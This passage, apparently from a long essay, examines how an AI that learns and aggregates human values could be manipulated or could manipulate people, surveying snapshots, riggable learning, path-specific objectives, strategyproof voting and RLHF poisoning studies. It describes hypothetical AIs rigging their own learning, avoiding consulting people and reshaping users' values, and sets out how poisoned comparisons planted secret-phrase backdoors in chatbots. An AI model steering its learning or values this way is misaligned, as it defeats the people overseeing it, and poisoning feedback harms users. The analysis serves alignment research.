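There seems to be no neutral theory of manipulation, but this may matter less than it appears to. Courts don't need one to set aside a will when somebody has put undue influence on a dying relative. They look for signs such as dependence, isolation and secrecy. People who disagree about autonomy can often agree that a particular method is unacceptable. Similarly, the philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in Noggle's survey, suggests identifying the specific feature of an influence that worries people and asking whether it is a problem. But agreement on the clear cases doesn't settle the unclear ones, and a faction that knows which signs the AI looks for can choose a method without them.

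Other philosophers doubt that there is a sharp line. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no strict definition and that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. One similarity is that the manipulator operates a person as if she were a machine. Ammann also allows for degrees of legitimacy. If they are right, an AI shouldn't sort people's values into genuine and manipulated ones. It could give a doubtful change partial weight, which would also give manipulators less reason to work just inside a fixed boundary.

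The AI would still have to decide what to do with the rest of the weight. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want houses and 40 want to keep the common, and the AI follows the majority. The faction manipulates 25 of the 60, so that 65 now want to keep the common. If the AI discovers this and ignores the 25, the common still wins, by 40 to 35, because 25 votes for houses are gone. To undo the manipulation, the AI has to know what the 25 wanted before and count them as still wanting it. If it gives a share *w* of each of the 25 votes to the resident's new view and the rest to the old one, the common gets 40 + 25*w* and the houses get 60 − 25*w*, so the houses win whenever *w* is below 0.4.

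## Can the learner use values from before the manipulation?

To undo the manipulation of the 25 residents, an AI has to know what they wanted before it happened. The simplest source is an earlier record, such as a survey from before the faction's campaign. If the town's AI has one, it doesn't need to judge which later changes were genuine. In a more ambitious approach, the AI could try to work out what people would want today if nobody had manipulated them.

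### Values at a fixed date

Designers could tell an AI to satisfy the values that people held just before superintelligent AI arrived. The AI couldn't interview anyone in the past, but it would have plenty of evidence, because people now leave behind huge numbers of posts, videos, purchase records and survey answers.

With a snapshot like this, nobody gains influence by changing people's values after the date, and the AI can't raise its score by making people easier to please. It might still change them while giving them what they used to want, as it did when it made Derek a poet.

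A snapshot of people's values includes any changes that others made to those values before it was taken. One taken in East Germany in 1989 would have included whatever effect forty years of communist schooling had on people's values. A snapshot would also count a recruit who has spent ten contented years in a sect as a sincere believer.

Announcing the snapshot date in advance makes this worse, because it gives every group a reason to act before then. If the faction's AI talked to everybody that morning, the shift in opinion might fade within weeks, but its effect on the snapshot would be permanent. The three hundred residents who wanted to edit their values would also have a deadline, as would their rivals.

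Designers could instead choose a date that has already passed, before anyone had a reason to prepare. The AI would then have to rely on whatever people wrote down at the time, and most residents probably never wrote about the riverside. An attacker could also forge or destroy old records, and factions could fight over the date. If 55% of residents wanted to keep the common ten years ago and 40% did five years ago, the people who want to keep it will argue for the earlier date.

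### Averages and penalties

An AI that keeps learning could use an average of people's values over a long period. Suppose 40% of residents have wanted the common for decades, and a campaign raises this to 65%. If the AI uses a 20-year average and the campaign's effect lasts, the average after *t* years is 40 + 1.25*t*, so the common wins after eight years. If the effect lasts only one year, the average never rises above 41.25%.

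Averaging is therefore a good defence against a scare just before a decision, but it only delays the effect of a lasting change. It delays the effect of good changes by just as long. If the residents had changed their minds because they learned that the houses would flood, the AI might build the houses anyway.

Another option is to let the AI follow people's current values but penalise it when those values move away from earlier ones:

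$$\text{score} = S(v_t) - \lambda\, d(v_t, v_0)$$

Here $S(v_t)$ is how well the AI satisfies the values people hold at time *t*, $d(v_t, v_0)$ is the distance between those values and the original ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The AI gained 90 points on each step after the first by converting Bob, so a penalty of 90 on each of those steps would remove the gain. But Diana's case has the same numbers, so the same penalty would stop the AI from encouraging her to exercise.

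Designers would also need to measure the distance between two sets of values. They could compare what each set implies about a long list of moral questions and count the disagreements, giving more weight to important questions. However, people with different values will also disagree about which questions are important. Choosing λ is also hard without knowing what future societies will be like. The AI has to measure distance from a fixed starting point, because if it penalised only rapid change, people's values could still drift anywhere given enough time.

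Some people will think it arrogant to make the values of the 2020s the permanent starting point. Designers could instead average the values of everyone who has ever lived, but only about one in fourteen of those people is alive now. Most of the weight would go to people who lived before modern science, many of whom accepted slavery. The AI would also have to guess what hunters valued during the last ice age.

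### A world without the AI

The AI could ask what people would want now if it had never existed. This allows values to develop after the AI starts work, and it removes some manipulation that a snapshot would preserve. The three hundred residents wanted to edit their values to influence the AI, so they would have had no reason to do it in a world where nobody expected an AI. The faction might not have run its summer camp either.

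But much manipulation has nothing to do with AI. Without AI, sects would still recruit, governments would rewrite textbooks, and contagious values would spread. The AI would also discard some good changes. If a woman left a sect because a chatbot helped her research its history, the AI would treat her as a believer, because without AI she would have stayed.

It is also unclear which world to imagine. If people had no AI because they had banned it, they would probably be more cautious than we are. If the AI existed but tried not to influence anyone, it would influence people anyway. Even chess programs, which were not built to change anyone's values, have changed how people play chess and what they admire in it. After thirty years, many of the town's residents would not exist in the imagined world, because their parents would never have met.

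The AI could rely less on a single imagined world by simulating many histories that start just before its arrival and differ in small, random ways. It would drop the histories that end in disaster and let the people in each remaining history rank the outcomes of all the remaining ones. Most people would probably rank their own world first, so the winner might be a world that many ranked second or third.

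This would work well against a campaign that succeeded through luck, since the campaign would fail in most of the other histories, but badly against a very contagious value, which would spread widely in nearly all of them.

If the people in the simulations also use this method, they would all move towards the same average, and their votes would no longer be independent. If they don't use it, the histories may drift so far apart that their inhabitants can't sensibly judge one another. The simulations would also have to include any powerful AIs that people built in each history, which may take more computing power than anyone will ever have.

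### Learning that the AI can't steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out exactly what it means for an AI to steer its own learning. Their AI is already acting while it learns which reward function to maximise. By the end it has a history *h* of everything it did and observed, and the learning process gives each possible reward function a probability based on that history. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of those reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is "unriggable" if

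$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy π, from any point onwards. In other words, no plan changes what the AI should expect to learn on average. Otherwise the process is "riggable".

A stronger condition is that the process is "uninfluenceable". The correct reward function *R* then depends only on which environment μ the AI is in, and the AI's actions can only help it find out which one that is:

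$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

In their main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine. She asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so it earns her 10 points if it is her goal, whereas medicine earns her 1. Whether she can steer the answer depends on what her parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Type of learning |
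|---|---|
| They agree, but she doesn't know which career they favour | Uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other says | Unriggable, because the odds are even whomever she asks, but influenceable, because her choice of parent decides the matter if they disagree |
| Her mother will say banking and her father medicine, and she knows this | Riggable, because she can choose her own goal |

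In the riggable case, the child asks her mother. She would do so even if it lost her a point whichever career was right, since 9 points are better than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also put a simulated robot in the child's place and found that it sometimes chose not to learn. In one version, the robot knows that both parents will say medicine, but treats the two careers as equally likely to be right until it asks. It expects 4.9 points if it heads for banking without asking, but would get less than 1 if it asked first. The town's AI might avoid consulting the residents for the same reason.

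An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose an AI is told to win a game of chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the AI can swap its goal so that it will want its opponent to win. Whether or not it makes the swap, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI makes the swap.

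Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if one allows enough possible environments, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable process with the same average reward functions and therefore the same best behaviour. However, the matching process may have very strange goals. In the second row of the table, for example, if both parents would say banking, the matching goal is 1.5 times the banking reward minus 0.5 times the medicine reward.

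One way to repair a learning process that an AI can influence is to have the AI use what it would have learned if it had behaved differently. Suppose an AI must maximise whatever reward function a person writes in a message. If she wrote the message an hour ago, the AI can't influence it. If she will write it an hour from now, the AI can forge it. But designers can tell the AI to use the reward function she would have written in an hour if they had never switched it on. Forging the message would then not help the AI learn what she would have written.

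More generally, designers choose a default policy, and the AI uses whatever reward function that policy would have led it to learn. The AI must predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. Designers also have to define everything the learning process refers to, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The result depends on the default. In the robot experiments, the default was to go straight to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition.

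The repair protects the learning process only from manipulation by the AI, so if a bank has already bribed the mother, the robot will still learn that it should become a banker. The repair also makes mistakes harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it is almost certainly riggable. An AI whose learning process nobody can modify is safer from manipulation, but its designers have to get nearly everything right before they switch it on.

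### Taking away the reward for changing people

Designers can also let an AI respond to people's current values but give it no credit for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for parts of the world they call "delicate", meaning hard to write a good goal for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

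They illustrate it with a robot whose task is to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push him into the river. An ordinary robot pushes him. A robot with a path-specific objective scores each action as if the person would stay where he is, so pushing him adds nothing to the score and the robot goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

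In the town, the AI would choose the action *a* that maximises

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ stands for the values that residents would have had if the AI had taken some default action. Without this restriction, the AI could raise the houses' score from 60 to 100 by first teaching everyone to love them. With a path-specific objective, the houses still score only 60 after the lessons, so the AI has no reason to teach them and chooses the compromise, which scores 68.

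Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions in the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. The first used the preferences readers would have had if the system had recommended articles at random, the second used a simple guess about how preferences usually drift, and the third used the preferences readers had at the start. All three reduced the change in readers' preferences by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy.

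The simulated readers' preferences still changed, because readers in the simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change them. A path-specific objective removes the AI's incentive to change people, but the AI can still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require whatever is being protected to be "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions.

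The evidence on writing assistants makes this doubtful, because those assistants changed people's opinions even though they had no incentive to. A recommender could do the same if the articles that interest someone most also happen to radicalise him.

The method also has practical limits. Designers need a correct causal model, and beyond a single step they can't generally measure the effects they need by experiment, though they can calculate them in a simulation. They must also be able to observe people's preferences and decide which ones the AI should have no incentive to change. If the default is that the AI does nothing, residents whom the faction has already manipulated will keep their new values, and the AI will count those values in full.

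### A person from before the AI existed

Some researchers have tried to give an AI a goal that refers to a particular person as they were before it started running. In 2022 the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The AI would look for its precursors, the agents who could have prevented it from running by acting differently. It would pick out its user among them, infer from her behavior what she wanted, and pursue that. The AI would gain nothing by manipulating her later, because its goal depends on what she wanted before she switched it on.

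In Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), a person receives a computer file before anyone runs the AI and has a limited time, perhaps a day, to write a reply. The AI's goal depends on what she would have written if the file had contained a different question, such as what an AI should do. If a day wasn't long enough, her reply could set a new question for another imagined version of the same day, and a chain of such days could add up to years of thought. The AI can't interfere, because the real day is over before the AI runs.

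Both proposals give a lot of power to one person or a small group. If somebody manipulated such a person before the crucial moment, the AI would inherit the manipulated values, and in QACI she would start every imagined day with them. An attacker who knew about the plan would only need to reach one person rather than a whole town.

Kosoy has developed PreDCA further under the name "physicalist superimitation". Leake and Persson set out a mathematical version of QACI in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, and believed it had "most critical details filled in". Neither proposal seems to have got beyond theory. Both need an AI that reliably pursues an exact mathematical goal, and present training methods don't produce one.

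### The price of old values

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order her some fast food. An assistant that works from her values at the time of the first instruction will refuse, which may be what she needs. But they also describe Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that works from his values at that time will keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

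If an AI did this to a whole society, the result would be value lock-in, where one set of values is fixed so firmly that later people can't revise it. People born after the date of the snapshot would have no say in those values. An AI that cared only about the snapshot would have the same reason as Gandhi to resist any change to its goal.

A snapshot of people's values would also be a poor guide to new questions. In 1900 nobody had a considered view on donating a kidney, since surgeons couldn't transplant one. People today have given little thought to whether an uploaded mind should be able to edit its own values, so an AI that relied on a snapshot taken now would act on their first impressions.

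One reply is that the AI can keep people's basic values fixed and still update their beliefs. Suppose a man wants everybody to flourish but thinks that foreigners hardly feel pain. Once he learns that this is false, he will care about their pain too, though his basic values haven't changed. Applying coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to people as they were on an earlier date would work roughly like this. It would reduce the disadvantage of using a snapshot, but it assumes that people's basic values can be separated from their beliefs about how to serve them. Most people have never made that separation. The prejudiced man who moved to a street of foreign neighbours may have started to care about them because he got to know them, rather than because he learned a fact.

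Having no fixed point is also risky, because each generation might approve of a small change to its values, with an AI's help, until people want things that everyone alive today would find horrifying. Scott Alexander's story of Gandhi and the pills describes the same process in one person. Our descendants might remove any safeguards against this once their values had drifted far enough, but if they couldn't remove them, they would no longer control their own future.

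How well a snapshot of people's values works therefore depends on the AI's job. Last year's values are probably good enough for an AI that will decide once, next year, what to build on a riverside, but they would be a very poor guide for one that will run the town for a century.

### Values from evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online post, proposes that an AI should take "human values" to mean the preferences about outcomes that evolution has given us, such as a liking for parks and seashores or a sense of fairness. These preferences are much older than any survey. Manipulating people doesn't change their genes, so these preferences should be much harder to manipulate than opinions.

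The post doesn't claim that scientists know what these preferences are, and it admits that much of evolutionary psychology is plausible stories that are hard to test. The definition also leaves many questions open. Human moral instincts clearly oppose an AI killing everyone, but they don't settle how to balance individual freedom against group unity. They presumably don't settle what to do with the riverside either, since we evolved to like both open water and shelter.

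Some evolved preferences are bad for us now. We love sugar because our ancestors rarely had too much of it. For such cases, the post falls back on something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

A reader objected that evolved values conflict with one another and include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, whereas concern for everybody is recent and unusual. The author answered that the definition covers only the preferences most people share. He also thought it could include evolved tendencies to respond to circumstances. For example, if people who grow up in dangerous times consistently put more weight on group unity, that tendency might itself be an evolved value. But a faction could exploit this by frightening a town's children for years, and the AI would treat their new loyalty to the group as a natural human response to danger.

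The proposal is weakest if people learn to engineer human nature. Parents who could edit their children's genes might make them more loyal to a religion or less willing to compromise, and those preferences would then be as innate as a liking for parks. Designers could tell the AI to use the gene pool of the 2020s, but that is another snapshot, and people could dispute its date too. It would also preserve traits that few people want to keep. Psychopathy, for example, might turn out to be largely genetic, and parents might edit it out until no psychopaths were left. An AI that used the 2020s gene pool would still give weight to what psychopaths would have wanted, unless someone decided that this change was an improvement and should count.

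## Can the rule for combining values be made hard to exploit?

Designers wouldn't have to decide which value changes are improvements if the aggregation rule gave people nothing to gain by changing their values. Economists have worked for fifty years on the closely related problem of how to stop people from misreporting their preferences.

### Rewarding honesty

Suppose 40 residents of the riverside town most want the common, 35 most want houses, and 25 most want a marina, with houses as their second choice. If the option with the most votes wins, the common wins with 40. The 25 can get a result they prefer by claiming to want houses, which then win by 60 to 40.

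A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that very few voting rules are strategyproof. Their theorem covers rules that ask everyone to rank the options and then pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular person always gets her favourite.

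The theorem no longer applies if designers drop one of its conditions. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof. So is picking a resident at random and giving her what she wants, because her answer matters only if she is picked. A third option is to limit the preferences people can have. Suppose five residents want 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 acres of housing, and each is happier the closer the result is to her own figure. If the AI takes the average, 5.2, the resident who wants 9 acres can claim to want 28 and get exactly 9. If the AI takes the median, 5, she can't raise it by exaggerating.

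*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this theory to the training of chatbots. It showed that one dishonest rater can ruin a method that tries to maximise everyone's total satisfaction if she claims to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody, including her, really cares about. But with *k* raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total in its worst case, or 10% with ten raters. This follows from Gibbard's work, because the method must in effect adopt one fixed rater's preferences or choose between two fixed answers, and the other raters may dislike everything it can choose.

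Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise. Their method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature, takes the median across raters, and assumes the worst where the data are uncertain. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as raters make more comparisons, roughly halving each time the number of comparisons quadruples. With enough raters and comparisons, the result approaches the best possible. However, the proof assumes that the AI can adjust every feature independently, which may not be true of a real chatbot, since longer answers, for instance, are usually also more detailed.

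In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) used real data to measure how much satisfaction is lost under rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. One such rule settles each question the way a randomly drawn person would. It produced less total satisfaction than the maximum possible, by 15.7% when people chose who should get a kidney, 26% when they compared chatbot answers, 31% when they distributed donated food and 41.8% when they decided whom a self-driving car should hit. The loss was larger where majorities were narrower. In theory it can be almost total, because a random draw gives no extra weight to a few people who care enormously about something that hardly matters to everyone else.

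Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF can resemble this lottery, and that it becomes strategyproof if raters always choose the answer they prefer. Real raters waver, so a rater can still gain by hiding her doubts. The result also assumes that the chatbot gives each answer about as often as raters choose it, but developers usually train for the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes RLHF as an implicit Borda count, in which an answer scores points for each rival it beats. Under a Borda count, a rater can help her favourite by ranking its main rival below answers she thinks are worse.

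### Groups that mean it

A group that has really changed its values has no need to lie, so schemes that only test or reward honesty won't stop it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions payments that encourage truthful answers to subjective questions even when nobody can check them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies how to adjust workers' influence over time so that they gain more by being honest than by lying. The three hundred residents who edited their values to detest any compromise would be answering honestly, so they would pass tests of honesty, collect the payments and keep their influence.

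A strategyproof rule offers more protection than that. Let $f$ be the rule, $v_i$ the values that person *i* holds, $v_{-i}$ everyone else's values and $u_i$ her satisfaction according to $v_i$. The rule is strategyproof if, for any other values $v_i'$ that she might report,

$$u_i(f(v_i, v_{-i})) \ge u_i(f(v_i', v_{-i}))$$

If she really adopts $v_i'$ and reports it truthfully, the outcome is the same as if she had lied. Under a strategyproof rule, that outcome is no better by her old values, so the rule also removes one person's incentive to change her own values. By the same reasoning, Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies to changing values, so most rules will sometimes reward a person for doing so.

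But the definition covers only one person at a time, and coordinated self-modification involves many. For example, the residents who wanted a marina and those who wanted a playground got both by coming to like each other's project. With a separate vote on each project, no single resident could have achieved this by lying. The two groups could have agreed to lie together, but each member would have been tempted to break the agreement and vote against the project she disliked. Changing their values removed that temptation, so they no longer had to trust each other.

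The median of a single number does resist manipulation by groups. Residents who want more than 5 acres of housing can't raise the median by asking for even more, even if they all do it together. But if the developer persuades the resident in the middle to want 7 acres instead of 5, the median rises to 7. No strategyproof rule prevents this, because the developer has changed someone else's values instead of misreporting his own.

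### Hostile raters

Developers already have to deal with cruder attacks. *RLHFPoison* (2023) showed that hostile raters could skew a reward model by submitting misleading rankings, for instance to make a chatbot's answers longer. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr (2023) measured how many false comparisons an attacker would need to make a chatbot obey harmful requests that contained a secret phrase. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful answers to such requests from 75% to 44%. But to make the chatbot itself obey reliably, they had to corrupt about 5%.

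Other experiments needed similar or smaller amounts. In 2024 Tim Baumgärtner and colleagues got a chatbot to praise or criticise a chosen subject by adding false comparisons equal to 1–5% of the data. Pankayaraj Pathmanathan and colleagues found that 0.5% could be enough against methods that train on comparisons directly, without a reward model. In 2025 Almog Hilel and colleagues showed that a single user could insert false facts into a model by voting on its answers, if the developer trained on those votes.

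These attacks had narrow aims. A secret phrase is a particularly easy target because honest raters never see it and so never contradict the attacker's ratings. Attackers would presumably need more false ratings to change a chatbot's answer to a question if thousands of honest people had also rated answers to it.

A robust average, such as the median, works well when most raters agree. If 95 raters give an answer 80 points and five attackers give it 0, the mean falls to 76 but the median stays at 80. The median works badly when opinion is divided. With 52 raters at 80 and 48 at 20, an attacker who corrupts three of the 52 moves the median from 80 to 20. Methods that discard unusual ratings can also remove those of an honest minority as if they were an attack.

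Removing inconsistent raters can change the result too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot or understand the same question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority view of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. Such a check might remove a lot of noise, but it would also favour the faction, because zealots answer the same way every time and people who can see both sides may not.

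*Users as Annotators* (2025) uses known differences in performance between models to judge the quality of unvetted users' ratings, and gives poor raters less weight. An attacker could probably score well by rating honestly on everything except the riverside. Identity checks would at least stop the attacker from posing as hundreds of people. John Douceur showed in 2002 that this is practically impossible to prevent unless a trusted authority vouches for each person's identity. But such checks shut out people without identity documents, and the faction's members would pass them because they are real residents.

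### Limiting what intensity can buy

Some rules limit what people can gain from having particular kinds of values, whether or not they report those values honestly. The simplest gives each person one vote, however much they care. Neither the resident who cares 61 times as much as her neighbours nor the man who wants one exact successor AI would then have extra influence.

A looser cap would let people show some intensity, but it would also encourage everyone to exaggerate up to the cap. If the cap is twice the usual intensity, the 40 people who love the common can still win by doubling the intensity they report. Even if each person has only one vote, groups can trade support, as the lovers of the marina and the playground did.

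Equal votes also fail people who have more at stake than their neighbours. Suppose new houses would benefit 60 residents by one unit each but flood the homes of the other 40, who would lose five units each. A majority vote would approve the houses even though the town would be worse off by 140 units.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest protecting such people with a floor, which limits how badly the AI's decisions may turn out for anyone. In the data on chatbot answers, which came from 2,387 people, floors prevented the worst outcomes but lowered average satisfaction. A few people who were hard to protect accounted for most of the drop. A floor gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it, so people can gain influence over the AI's decisions by becoming easy to hurt.

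Suppose the town requires every option to score at least 0.3 with every resident. At first only the compromise passes, since one side rates it 0.8 and the other 0.6. If a single resident comes to rate it 0, nothing passes, and the town can neither build houses nor formally protect the common. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a limit on how much the rest of the population may lose by accommodating one person. This limit would weaken that resident's veto, but also the protection for people whose homes might flood.

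### Refusing to count spite

A strategyproof rule can still have terrible results if people's honest wishes are terrible. If the AI drew residents by lot, a spiteful 1% would get their way 1% of the time. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should ignore antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought that utilitarians help people out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another.

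This would remove the bargaining power that people gain from spite in the imaginary parliament. The 1% who would torment everyone else could then demand only about 1% of the resources. But a group could make itself harder to satisfy instead, or learn to want the same harm for a more respectable reason. Cederborg's fanatic believes heretics deserve punishment, so he doesn't think he is malicious. An AI that dismissed his belief as malice might also dismiss the anger of crime victims who want the offender in prison.

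Ronald Dworkin, also writing in 1977, drew a distinction that depends less on motives. Personal preferences are about what someone gets herself, and external preferences are about what other people get. For example, people who never swim may want the town to build a pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin thought counting this wish would give the swimmers an unfair advantage, because it would add other people's support to their own. If the AI ignored all external preferences, the fanatic's wish would not count, however he justified it.

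However, Dworkin's rule would also exclude a resident's wish to keep the common for other people's grandchildren and a free person's wish to end slavery. Animals would lose protection too, because Arbital relies on humans who care about animals to protect them, and the rule wouldn't count those humans' wishes for animals. A man who wants heretics gone could still get his wish counted by learning to find the sight of them unbearable, which would make the wish a personal one.

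In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin defended filtering partly because people have several sets of preferences and don't want all of them to guide public decisions. He thought people do some of the filtering themselves when they have to defend their wishes in public. Few people could complain that such a filter silenced them, but like the one in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), it wouldn't stop a group that had deliberately become spiteful.

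### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg suggests a narrower filter. If somebody has a wish about Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the AI, the AI should count that wish only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of it. People's kindness towards each other would still count, but the fanatic's wish to punish Steve would not, and neither would a 51% majority's mild wish to hurt the other 49%.

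Cederborg thinks excluding known fanatics isn't enough, because the AI would still adopt billions of people's wishes about Steve without giving him any control over those wishes. Cederborg considers some such control necessary for an AI that takes its goals from everyone, but far from sufficient.

A spiteful group could try to get around the rule by acquiring the belief that harming Steve is good for him, as an inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul. The AI could block this by using Steve's own idea of his well-being, although the group might then try to change that idea. Manipulating Steve until he approves of the harm would also get around the rule. A group could even want to create new minds and hurt them, since nobody asked those minds for approval before they existed.

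The rule is hardest to apply when a wish affects Steve without being about him. Suppose Steve is a burglar who doesn't approve of his neighbours' wish to lock him up. They also wish for Alice, whose house he robs, to be safe. Alice approves of that wish, so it counts, and the AI may lock Steve up to satisfy it. But the faction can exploit this too. It can wish for the land under Steve's house to become a meadow, and because that wish is about land, the AI may evict him to satisfy it. If the AI instead refuses to harm Steve even as a side effect, he can veto his own arrest and perhaps his taxes.

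### Changing what happens if talks fail

Designers could change what the delegates in the imaginary parliament expect to happen if they don't agree, instead of filtering wishes. Yudkowsky accepted that the random-dictator baseline shouldn't be used for this, but he didn't choose a replacement in his note on Arbital.

One possibility is that the future stays empty if people fail to agree. A threat to torment people would then be ineffective, because nobody would expect the fanatics to win a lottery. But people who came to regard an empty future as almost as good as any other could demand a lot in return for agreeing. If failure instead left everything as it is now, people who are already comfortable would have the advantage, and the poor would have to make concessions to improve their lives.

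The most promising baseline may be to give each person an equal share of resources, to use as they liked without harming others. A 1% faction would then get exactly 1%, however much it hated its neighbours. But somebody would have to define harm, and a disabled resident might need more than an equal share to live equally well. Some resources are also hard to divide, since 10,000 residents could not do much with one ten-thousandth of a riverside each. Powerful governments might also reject any baseline that gave them less than they could take by force.

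### A veto for the contributors

Arbital considers what to do if most people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be horrifying. For instance, 90% of humanity might want a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. The page suggests a check by the people who contributed to the AI project:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes and works out what to do.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and lets them approve or reject the result but not amend it.
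3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes or welfare.
4. The contributors approve or reject this fallback. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

Arbital adds two precautions against tactical behaviour. The AI ignores any worry about the check among the people it extrapolates, so the threat of a veto can't influence the first result. It also ignores any hope the contributors have of getting a better result by rejecting one. They have to judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

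This would probably stop a cruel majority, or a mind virus that had infected most of the public but few of the contributors. Arbital describes the fallback as poetic justice, since people who think it acceptable to ignore others have little basis for objecting when the AI ignores them.

But the check also lets attackers focus on a few thousand contributors, who are much easier to persuade than all of humanity. A rich faction could also buy weight by funding the project, though its gain would be limited because contributors can only veto the result. The fallback takes influence only from people who would ignore others, so a resident who cares about her neighbours but detests the compromise would keep all of hers. So might the inquisitor, who cares about Steve's soul. People who had no chance to contribute, such as children and uncontacted tribes, are most clearly at a disadvantage. They count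 in the first extrapolation but have no vote on whether to accept it.

Arbital also discusses letting one real person look at the result and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The other project members would then learn nothing that could help them adjust the result to suit themselves. But the simulated future might contain something that manipulates whoever looks at it.

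### Asking which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to avoid adding up preferences. A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult question, such as how an AI should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If a participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to when making them. It then summarises their answer on a "values card", which they can edit.

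Participants next read short stories, written by GPT-4, about people who move from one value to another, and say whether each person has become wiser. If most say yes, the researchers add a link between the two values. These links form a "moral graph". Values rank highest if people reach them by following many such links, much as a search engine ranks a web page by the pages that link to it.

In a trial, 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation each spent about 15 minutes discussing three questions. Together they produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. About 89% felt well represented, and about the same share thought the graph was fair even if their own value hadn't won. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had chosen those people as experts.

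The method aims to resist outside influence. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a speech can give people a slogan but not easily a history of living by a value. In the trial, people whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as others to say that their cards expressed what they cared about. This shows that the interviews didn't alienate them, but nobody tried to manipulate the process. The paper claims robustness only for well-meaning participants and says that malicious ones would require other measures.

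A moral graph has one advantage over the rules that add up utilities. If three hundred residents came to detest the compromise, they would gain nothing unless other participants also thought detesting it was wiser. But a bloc could influence those judgments. Each participant judged three stories, so the trial collected at most 1,500 judgments, or 15 for each link in the final graph. The software also showed people stories close to their own values, so eight allies with similar values might have decided a typical link. Whoever controlled the model that wrote the stories could have had more influence, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases are a weakness.

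The summer camp would be harder to defend against than a slogan, because teenagers who had spent years living by their loyalty to the common would have plenty of sincere stories to tell the chatbot. An honest reformer could also lose if most participants didn't yet see her new value as wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues left the task of training a model on the graph for later work, and no major developer seems to have used a moral graph in a released model.

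## Can people's own reflection be protected?

An aggregation rule can limit what a faction gains by changing its own members' values, but it does little for a resident whose values someone else has changed. Such changes are hard to repair afterwards, so designers could try to protect people while they are still working out what they want.

### Thinking somewhere safe

Wei Dai, who warned that AI would help people corrupt each other's values, also proposed a defence in 2018. He thinks human values lead to sensible answers only in situations fairly similar to those that shaped them. For example, someone might discover that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and wonder whether it is acceptable to shut the game down after saving it. They would also have to decide whether it matters if they never plan to restart it, or if another computer is running identical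 creatures. Few people have reliable instincts about this, so an AI would be wrong to treat their first reactions as their real values.

Dai's approach, which he calls a hybrid, has four steps:

1. Designers describe a group of idealised people. These might be accurate software copies of human brains, living together in a familiar, supportive virtual world that no manipulator can reach.
2. They give the AI a final goal that refers to the values this group would settle on after reflecting for as long as it liked.
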